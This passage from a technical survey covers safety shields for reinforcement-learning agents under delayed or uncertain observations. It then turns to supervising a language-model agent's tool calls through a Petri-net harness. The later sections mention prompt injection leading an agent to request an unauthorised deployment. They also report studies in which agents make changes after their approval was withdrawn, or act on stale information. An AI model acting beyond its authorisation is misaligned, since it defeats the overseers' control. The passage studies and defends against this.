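As with other probabilistic shields, the permitted risks can add up over a run. With ε = 0.95, a controller that took a 5% risk at every step would have a 49% chance of staying safe for 14 steps. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore raise ε from 0 in small increments. For each value, they compute the probability that the actual controller stays safe under the shield, and they stop when it reaches the desired level δ. They prove that this search succeeds whenever δ is no higher than the safest controller's probability of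 staying safe, because raising ε only removes actions and at ε = 1 only the safest ones are left. If the controller is a person whose choices are unpredictable, the algorithm assumes the worst behaviour that the shield permits, so the guarantee covers every operator.

### Results in simulation and on a model car

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid with a moving obstacle. In the other, a car follows a leader that accelerates and brakes unpredictably, and must stay at least 5 metres behind it. Longer delays made the shields stricter, so the robot more often ran out of time before reaching its goal and the car kept a larger distance. Lowering δ reversed these effects but led to more collisions. Shields that used the delay probabilities were less strict than shields that always assumed the maximum delay.

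| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | random, up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: states | 484 | 2,420 | 12,100 | 60,500 | 75,504 |
| Car: computing time | 0.015 s | 0.044 s | 0.3 s | 2.2 s | 34 s |
| Grid: states | 8,192 | 40,960 | 204,800 | 1,024,000 | 1,277,952 |
| Grid: computing time | 1.7 s | 20 s | 176 s | 1,424 s | 3,957 s |

The growth in the number of states is consistent with a choice of five actions at each step, in which case a random delay of up to three steps requires 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 copies of the original states.

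In the hardware test, a small model car followed another one indoors and sent its laser scans over congested Wi-Fi. It had to stay at least 0.2 metres behind, and it broke this rule without a shield but not with either of the two shields. The average distance was under 1.25 metres while the delay was below 100 milliseconds, and rose to about 1.5 metres when the delay reached about 200 milliseconds. The shield that used measured delay probabilities let the car follow significantly more closely than the one that assumed the maximum delay. These runs used ε = 0.95, which is the threshold for single actions, not a safety probability for the whole run. Confirming a safety probability of 95% by testing alone would take 59 runs without a violation (at 95% confidence), so any such figure depends mainly on the model.

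### Why the delay model matters

An error in the delay probabilities can be as serious as an error in the model of the robot. Suppose that 1% of a robot's messages are late and that it hits something whenever two messages in a row are late. If each message is late independently of the others, the risk of a collision is about one in 10,000 per step, or about 9% over 1,000 steps and 97% over 36,000, which is an hour at ten steps per second. If late messages instead come in bursts, so that after a late message the next one is late half the time, the risk over 1,000 steps is about 92%, even though the share of late messages is still 1%.

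Narasimhan and colleagues' model can represent such bursts because the next delay depends on the present one. But the model multiplies the probability of the delay by the probability of the robot's movement, so the delay cannot depend on where the robot is. If the signal is weakest in the corner where people are most likely to step out, the real risk is higher than the computed risk.

The maximum delay is also hard to establish from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that sampling alone cannot prove that a transition never occurs. If the delay never exceeds the assumed maximum in 20,000 independent measured steps, the chance of exceeding it could still be as high as about one in 6,700 per step (at 95% confidence). At ten steps per second, that would average about once every 11 minutes. The model has no state for a delay above the maximum, so the robot needs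 a fallback, such as stopping.

If the requirement is absolute safety, the probabilities of the delays do not matter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) compute shields for agents that cannot observe the full state. The shield tracks the set of states the agent might be in, much like the driving shields' forward set, and permits an action only if the agent can still stay safe from every set that could result. The set alone is not enough, because it summarises the past and does not show where an action may lead. In the experiments, agents given the set but no shield still made unsafe choices.

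Carr and colleagues prove that a conservative abstraction is enough for such a shield, as it is for Alshiekh and colleagues' shields. Late readings are one form of partial observation, so the same reasoning applies to random delay. Absolute safety depends on which delays are possible, regardless of how often they occur. If a delay can be arbitrarily long, the agent could always go another thousand steps without a reading, so it is absolutely safe only if it could stay safe without any further readings, for example by standing still.

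### Computing the shield while the agent moves

Narasimhan and colleagues compute their shield before the robot starts. In a large environment this can take too long, because the computation has to cover every state, including those the agent never reaches. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse only the decision that the agent will face next. An agent in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing, and the shield uses this time as follows:

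1. When the agent leaves a crossing, the shield works out where the other agents could be when it reaches the next one, and how likely each possibility is.
2. It builds a model of everything that could happen in a fixed number of steps after that, called the horizon.
3. For each corridor the agent could take next, it computes the probability of a collision in this model, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.
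4. When the agent arrives, the shield blocks every corridor that is too much riskier than the safest one.

With a strictness of 0.5, for example, the shield allows a corridor only if it is at most twice as risky as the safest one. The shield always allows the safest corridor, so it never blocks every choice.

The test case was a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all apples of its own colour before its opponent finishes its own, or by cutting the opponent off. With a horizon of 15 steps, the learning snake never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield, while a snake that trained and played without one won 54.

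Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 computations for each horizon and snake length. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest computation took about three seconds. Near 30 steps, the average was more than ten seconds. For comparison, they cite a shield with a 10-step horizon for a similar game, which took about six hours to compute in advance.

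### When the analysis is late

These measured times don't guarantee a maximum. If all 200 computations finish within a second, up to about 1.5% of later ones could still take longer (at 95% confidence). Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may reach the crossing before the shield has finished computing, so they recommend the method only where the agent has an alternative, such as waiting.

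Waiting is safe only if nothing can run into the agent in the meantime. It also makes the analysis out of date, because the shield assumed that the agent would leave the crossing at once, and the other agents keep moving while it waits. The designer should therefore include waiting among the choices that the shield analyses, or let the agent stop only where the others cannot reach it. The water tank allowed a simpler solution because only the agent was slow, whereas here the check itself is late. The tank's shield could always check a default action in time.

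Letting the agent choose for itself is worse, because an agent trained under a shield may never have learned to avoid danger. Könighofer and colleagues tested this in a game where a snake tries to cut off its opponent. When playing without a shield, the agent trained without one won 870 of 1,000 games, and the agent trained under one won 698. With a shield, they won 913 and 906. Penalising the learner for every blocked action raised the 698 to at most 776. Carr and colleagues had better results when they phased the shield out, although trained agents without a shield still sometimes acted unsafely.

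Even an analysis that finishes on time can rest on old information. Suppose the opponent has a 1% chance of turning towards the crossing, and one corridor leads to a certain collision if it does. The shield computes a 1% risk for this corridor and may permit it. If the opponent does turn that way just before the agent arrives, the risk becomes 100%. Könighofer and colleagues recompute the shield after each of the opponent's decisions, but only if enough time remains. A corridor with a computed risk of zero avoids this problem because it is safe within the horizon whatever the opponent decides.

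### Training agents to cope with delay

Other researchers train the agent itself to perform well under delay. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on four simulated walking and running robots. Scores were scaled so that soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, scored 100 with no delay. It scored 40 with one step of delay and 5 with four.

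This learner has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Only the actor has to work in real time, so Wang and colleagues trained the critic on the true states, which are available once the late readings arrive. At a delay of four steps, this raised the score from 5 to 74. Also giving the actor its own recent actions raised the score to 78, and the best variant reached 92.

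Other methods deal with random delay. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) lets the agent use a reading only after it has received and used all earlier ones. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025), the agent computes its decision without knowing the delay, and a separate layer selects the action to take once the delay is known. Narasimhan and colleagues' shield also acts at that point.

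None of these scores is a safety guarantee. A robot that runs well on average may still fall occasionally, and its training doesn't rule out any particular action. But training can complement a shield, because an agent trained for delay should propose fewer unsafe actions, so the shield has to intervene less often.

### The probabilistic guarantees of 2026

Narasimhan and colleagues' guarantee requires knowing the probabilities for both the robot and the delay. Work from 2026 clarifies what a shield can guarantee when some risk is allowed and removes the need to know the probabilities exactly.

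*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that shields that compare each action with the safest one in the same state, as Könighofer and colleagues' shield does, do not limit the risk of the whole run. In a power-management test with a limit of 1%, one variant left the probability of a violation at 47.9%, the same as without a shield.

They also prove that, when some risk is allowed, a shield cannot in general be both safe and maximally permissive. In their example, a system moves at random to one of two states. Each state offers a safe action and one that certainly leads to a violation, and the allowed probability of a violation is 50%. An agent that would take the dangerous action in only one of the states respects this limit, while an agent that would take it in both does not. The shield cannot distinguish the two agents because each run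 reaches only one of the states.

Heck and colleagues' own shields therefore give up some permissiveness. They build a list of permitted choices, adding a choice only if even the worst agent that follows the list would stay within a set limit on the probability of a violation. In one drone test, the unshielded agent reached a bad state with a probability of 91%. With the limit set at 20%, the new shield permitted 73% of the agent's choices, compared with 16% for a shield for absolute safety, and the probability of a violation was 19.7%. The new shield answered more than 700 queries per second on average, which is fast enough for a robot that decides ten times per second, but this average does not guarantee that every answer arrives in time.

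The shield may extend its list only between runs. If it extended the list during a run, it could permit the dangerous action in whichever of the two states the system had reached. The total probability of a violation would then be 100%, even though each version of the list is safe.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the impossibility result by requiring more information from the agent. The agent has a risk budget, and with each action it declares how it divides the remaining budget among the possible next states. In the example, the agent would have to choose, before the random move, the state in which it may take the dangerous action. The shield can then permit safe behaviour without also permitting the unsafe combination.

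*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) learns ranges for the transition probabilities while the agent trains, not from samples taken beforehand. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one permits it and so collects more data. These shields ignore the risk that the agent has already taken, so they do not limit the risk of the whole run. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of its learned risk estimates, and its theory covers mainly deterministic environments.

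| | What the designer needs | Limit on the risk of the whole run | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narasimhan and colleagues | probabilities for robot and delay | yes | random, up to a maximum |
| Heck and colleagues | probabilities for the plant | yes | none |
| *Robust Shielding* | samples, plus the possible transitions or their minimum probability | yes, with a chosen confidence | none |
| Brorholt and colleagues | the possible transitions | no | none |

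The shields in the three works from 2026 handle uncertain probabilities but not late readings, since they receive the current state at every step. They could in principle be combined with Narasimhan and colleagues' larger process, which is also a finite Markov decision process. Uncertain delay probabilities would then become uncertain transition probabilities, which a robust shield can handle. Sampling the larger process directly would be impractical, because the grid with random delay has 6.4 million state-action pairs. If the delay does not depend on the robot's position, the designer could instead measure the original grid's 40,960 pairs, measure the four delay distributions separately, and combine the results.

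## A language-model agent whose tool calls pass through a supervisor

A language-model agent acts by writing requests, called tool calls, that the software around the model executes, for example to edit files, send emails or release software. Like a robot with a remote controller, the agent may act on old information, because the model often takes seconds to choose a call while other people and programs keep changing the same files and services. The agent may also read text in which an attacker has hidden instructions (prompt injection), so a designer can't rely on the model to follow the rules.

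Gu and Zhu apply Ramadge and Wonham's theory to the harness, the software that executes the tool calls. The harness keeps a record of past events and uses it to admit or refuse each call. The safety proof assumes that this record is always up to date, but some of the events it must include happen in services that the harness does not control.

### Approvals that the agent can spend

The record is a Petri net, made of places that hold marks and transitions that represent events. A transition can fire when its input places hold the marks it needs. Firing removes those marks and puts new ones in its output places. The net's state, called its marking, is the distribution of marks over all places. The agent's tool calls are controllable transitions, while tool results, human decisions and incidents are uncontrollable.

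Suppose each approval by a reviewer puts one mark into an initially empty place called Approved, and each deployment removes one. After *a* approvals and *d* deployments, the place holds *a* − *d* marks. This number cannot be negative, so deployments never outnumber approvals. A simple "approved" flag would not enforce this limit, because it would stay set after the first deployment and the agent could deploy again without a new approval. To make a condition reusable, the designer has the transition take the mark and immediately put it back.

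Marks can also carry data. If an approval contains a hash, a short code computed from the approved software's contents, the agent cannot use that approval to deploy a different version.

If the number of possible markings is finite, Gu and Zhu can compute the maximally permissive supervisor in advance by removing dangerous states in rounds. While the agent runs, the harness only looks up what the supervisor permits at the current marking.

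### Four checks for every call

The harness executes a call only if it passes four checks:

1. An interface can translate the request into a controllable transition of the net.
2. A validator accepts the arguments, for example because an email's recipient is on a list of permitted addresses.
3. The current marking enables the transition.
4. The supervisor permits the transition at this marking.

Suppose a reviewer approves version A of a program, and this approval puts a mark with A's hash into Approved. When the agent asks to deploy A, the interface finds the matching transition, the validator accepts the request, the mark enables the transition, and the supervisor permits it. The harness starts the deployment and removes the mark. If an injected instruction then makes the agent ask for another deployment, the harness refuses, however the request is worded, because Approved is empty.

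Gu and Zhu tested the third check with a scripted agent, running 10,000 simulations for each rate of injected deployment requests. The agent also requested some legitimate steps too early, so even without injections, about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorised deployment when the calls were unchecked or checked only by a filter for malicious text. The harness prevented every unauthorised deployment and refused about 1.5 legitimate but early requests per run. The simulations included no freezes or other incidents, so they did not test whether the record stays up to date.

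After each refusal, the model has to run again to make a new request. The maximally permissive supervisor does not always minimise the number of model calls. In one of Gu and Zhu's examples, the agent can finish its task directly or first enter a state that is safe in itself but where it tends to request a forbidden action. If it enters this state half the time and then makes the forbidden request 99% of the time, it needs 51 calls on average. Under a stricter supervisor that never lets it enter, it needs two on average. Gu and Zhu show how to compute the supervisor that minimises the expected number of calls, given an estimate of the agent's behaviour. This supervisor forbids everything the maximally permissive one forbids, so it remains safe even if the estimate is wrong.

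### From the net to the running system

Gu and Zhu prove that if the supervisor is safe on the net and four assumptions hold, every state the running system reaches is safe. The fourth assumption has two parts, one for actions and one for events. The examples of failure in the table are theirs.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Initial correspondence | the first marking describes the real system | the net starts with an approval that no human gave |
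| Step simulation | the marking still describes the system after every step | the interface mistakes the deletion of the production database for the deletion of a test copy |
| Safety reflection | every real state described by an allowed marking is safe | the designer forgot to forbid markings in which a password has leaked |
| Complete mediation of actions | every consequential action passes the four checks | the agent calls the deployment service directly |
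| Complete mediation of events | every outside event enters the net | an incident freezes releases, but the harness never records it |

The proof uses the same kind of induction as for the synchronous closed loop and also proves that the marking describes the real system after every step. This depends on synchrony, so Gu and Zhu add timing requirements. The harness must receive the report of every outside event before it admits the next action, and an admitted action must take effect before another outside event occurs. The release and freeze example already needed these two requirements. The harness must also process requests and events one at a time, so that it checks and fires each transition at the same marking, and it may record an event only after the event has occurred.

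A single queue inside the harness is enough to process requests and events one at a time, even if several agents make requests at once. This prevents two agents from using the same approval. But code inside the harness cannot ensure that a remote service carries out an action immediately or reports an event on time, so the theorem has to assume both.

### Why a late report goes unnoticed

A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the outside world, can enforce complete mediation of the agent's actions. For example, the designer can give the passwords for all tools only to a trusted part of the harness, so that the agent cannot use the tools directly. But a sandbox restricts only what the agent does, so it cannot make an outside service report an event.

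Some events reach the harness automatically. It receives the result of a tool call because it made the call, and it can require reviewers to approve through its own interface. Incidents and completed rollouts happen outside the harness, so their source has to report them.

If a report does not fit the current marking, the harness stops admitting calls and alerts a human, much like the error mode of Prenzel and Provost's factory controller. A late report of a freeze does not trigger this stop, because a freeze is possible both before and after a release. If the clocks agree, timestamps would let the harness detect that it had admitted a release during a freeze, but only after it had done so.

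### A freeze during the rollout

In the simpler release example, a release took effect at once, so a later freeze did no harm. In Gu and Zhu's full model, the rollout takes time. The agent plans a change, runs tests and a security scan, asks for a review, and starts the rollout after approval. Starting the rollout uses up the approval and is possible only if no freeze is in force. The deployment infrastructure completes the rollout later, without further action by the agent. The release must not go live during a freeze, even if the freeze began after the rollout started.

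Synthesis first removes the state in which a rollout is in progress during a freeze, because the rollout could complete and put the release live. It then removes the state in which a rollout is in progress with no freeze, because a freeze could begin. Starting a rollout always leads to one of these states, so no safe supervisor can permit one. This holds even if every message arrives instantly.

A nonblocking supervisor would also have to prevent approvals, because an approval that the agent can never use leaves the task unfinished. In reality, reviews are uncontrollable, so no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

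Gu and Zhu solve this by adding a later step that the supervisor can still block. The completed rollout only prepares the release, and a separate *publish* command puts it live. If a freeze begins during the rollout, the supervisor blocks *publish* until the freeze ends, and the agent can either wait or discard the release.

| Model of the rollout | Markings reachable under the supervisor | Can the agent deploy? |
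|---|---|---|
| one phase, supervisor can block completion | 28 | yes |
| one phase, completion is uncontrollable | 20 | no |
| two phases, completion is uncontrollable | 30 | yes |

The first row shows why the designer has to classify events correctly. It describes a supervisor that could stop a rollout in progress, which the real infrastructure does not allow. Such a supervisor would look safe and useful but be neither, because the rollout would complete anyway, sometimes during a freeze. With the rates that Gu and Zhu use in a later example, on average a rollout takes one unit of time, and a freeze begins after 50 units and lasts five. A one-phase rollout that starts outside a freeze would go live during a freeze about 1.6% of the time.

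The start of a one-phase rollout is effectively a command that takes effect late. Using two phases makes the slow rollout harmless and gives the dangerous step, publishing, its own check. If the rollout takes ten minutes and publishing takes one second, the period in which a freeze can cause a violation is 600 times shorter. A freeze can still begin after the supervisor permits *publish* and before the release goes live. The synthesised supervisor is safe only because the theorem assumes that no freeze begins in that interval.

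### Agents that act on what they read earlier

Programmers call the underlying error *time of check to time of use*. A program checks a condition and acts on it later, when it may no longer hold. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study dedicated to this error in language-model agents. In 56 of 66 tasks involving banking, messages, travel and office work, it found a step that relied on information from an earlier call and could go wrong if that information changed. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, listed only two papers on the problem.

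*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), a later study, deliberately changed the information. In one task, agents had to book a clinic appointment whose location changed after they had read it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 cases without help, in two when a message reminded it to check the source, and in 15 when the confirmation page showed the new location. In a second task, the maximum payment for an insurance claim changed. Opus 5 checked again on its own and succeeded in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one case without help and in nine when it saw the current policy again.

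Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, changed files just after an agent had read them. The three models tested each answered 15 to 24 of 40 questions correctly, and 23 to 31 when alerted that a file had changed. They answered all 40 correctly when the software around the model updated the old text, or removed it and prompted the model to read the file again.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what agents do when they lose permission. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent had begun, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change.

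| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable 5's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. GPT-5.6 Sol did well with the status tool because it used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models used it in at most half of theirs. In the clinic test, the notice probably worked better than the reminder because it described what had changed. Most of Qwen's remaining violations happened because it requested the preparation and the final change together, before any notice could arrive.

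These rates come from tests designed to produce the error, so they do not measure how often it happens in normal use. Even so, they show that a designer cannot rely on the model to do the check.

Gu and Zhu's harness does not depend on what the model remembers. If the net records that an approval is no longer valid, an agent that missed the change will only have its call refused. But the net protects only the facts it contains. It could let an agent approve an insurance claim for an amount calculated from an old limit, because the amount is an argument of the call rather than a fact in the net. The validator would have to check the amount against the current limit, and Gu and Zhu do not analyse the validator.

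### Asking again before acting

Gu and Zhu suggest querying the source of a freeze before each release. This works even if the source's reports are slow, although the answer can still go out of date. The source must answer from its current records rather than an older copy. The harness must refuse the release if it receives no answer, so releases stop whenever the source is unavailable. The method does not work with a service that only sends notifications.

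Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested such a check on agents that operate websites, where a page can change while the model plans its next click. Their software monitors the page during planning and cancels the action if a relevant part has changed. This reduced the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second. Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of calls into one tool, so that the model no longer had to run between them, and the average gap fell from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. Together with two other measures, this reduced the share of runs containing the error from 12% to 8%, a difference of only about three of the 66 tasks.

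Lilienthal and Hong describe the combined calls as atomic, but an outside event can still occur in the remaining 0.07 seconds. If freezes began once a week at random times and the gap were a tenth of a second, a freeze would begin during the gap in about one of every six million releases. But the times may be related, as on a production line, because a freeze may follow an incident that another release caused minutes earlier. An attacker who controls a website can also time a change to fall within the gap.

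Santos-Grueiro tested this remaining gap by withdrawing approvals either before or after the last check. When the workflow rechecked approval just before each change, it stopped all 15 changes whose approval had been withdrawn before the check and none of the 15 whose approval was withdrawn after it.

### Checking and acting in one step

To close the gap completely, the service has to check and act in one indivisible operation, like the release server that keeps its own record of freezes. A database can do this by locking the relevant records until it has checked the approval and made the change.

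Santos-Grueiro compared the atomic check with weaker methods on three small services, using 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised changes. All methods let the authorised changes through. Without any check, the services also made all 12 unauthorised changes. Rechecking the resource just before each change reduced this to nine, and the atomic check reduced it to zero.

An atomic check also helps when an agent requests several actions at once. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models requested two changes to a ticket in one message. The reviewer had approved both changes for version 7 of the ticket, but the first change turned it into version 8. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, made both changes in all five cases, while the system with an atomic check refused the second. A factory controller makes a similar mistake when it starts two machines from one reading, although starting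 one should block the other.

For the release agent, the release service would need to read the current record of freezes when it publishes. This is straightforward if the service shares a database with the source of the freezes.

### When approval and action belong to different services

If two services keep separate records, neither can lock the other's. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a reservation, which permits one exact action, can be used only once and soon expires. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same operation. This prevents the agent from using an approval twice, but withdrawing the approval does not cancel a reservation already issued. If reservations last ten seconds, a release could still go live almost ten seconds after a freeze begins, or slightly later if the clocks disagree.

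Shortening the lifetime makes reservations expire before the agent can use them. In a test with 16 simultaneous workers, almost none finished within a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, because the client program alone typically delayed each reservation by 342 milliseconds. After a change to the client reduced this delay to about 21 milliseconds, more than 95% finished in time.

A designer could make the guarantee exact by having the source of the freeze wait until all reservations have expired before it declares the freeze in force. The freeze then waits for the release, as if the two shared a lock. This delay is acceptable for a planned freeze, but in an emergency even ten seconds may be too long. The approach is impossible if the freeze comes from another company that has not agreed to wait.

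Many outside services offer no reservations. Some accept a change only if the item still has a given version number, but this number does not change when someone withdraws an approval. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, this check stopped none of the changes that had lost their approval. Websites offer even less. Jiang and colleagues point out that a browser cannot freeze a page while an agent checks it and clicks.

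### Actions that nobody can take back

A two-phase rollout needs a service that can prepare a release without publishing it. An email server cannot do this, but the software around the agent can hold the email back until everything else is ready. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because another step had failed. Its system sent none of them. A method that carries out each step immediately and tries to reverse it after a failure sent 400. When the designer wrongly classified email as reversible, the *Atomix* system sent 300.

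Holding an action back until the other steps are complete does not ensure that the agent still has permission to take it. Santos-Grueiro ran Atomix with and without an atomic check of the approval. Without the check, the system made ten publications, six of them unauthorised. With it, the system made the four authorised publications and refused the other six, two of which had passed an earlier check.

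Once the software releases an action, it can't rely on being able to undo it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system, which handles released effects through audit or compensation. If a task includes two irreversible actions, such as publishing a release and emailing customers, the second may fail after the first has succeeded. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no software on the agent's side can rule this out, because both services would have to support a shared commit protocol, which ordinary web services and email servers lack.

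If Gu and Zhu's harness sends *publish* and receives no reply, it cannot determine whether the release is live, so it cannot update the marking reliably. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends treating the outcome as unknown and querying the service about the original request by its identifier, instead of sending a new request. The service must also refuse to carry out the same operation twice. Until the service answers, the harness should treat the approval as used and the release as possibly live. If the service cannot look up past requests, a human has to find out what happened before the agent continues.
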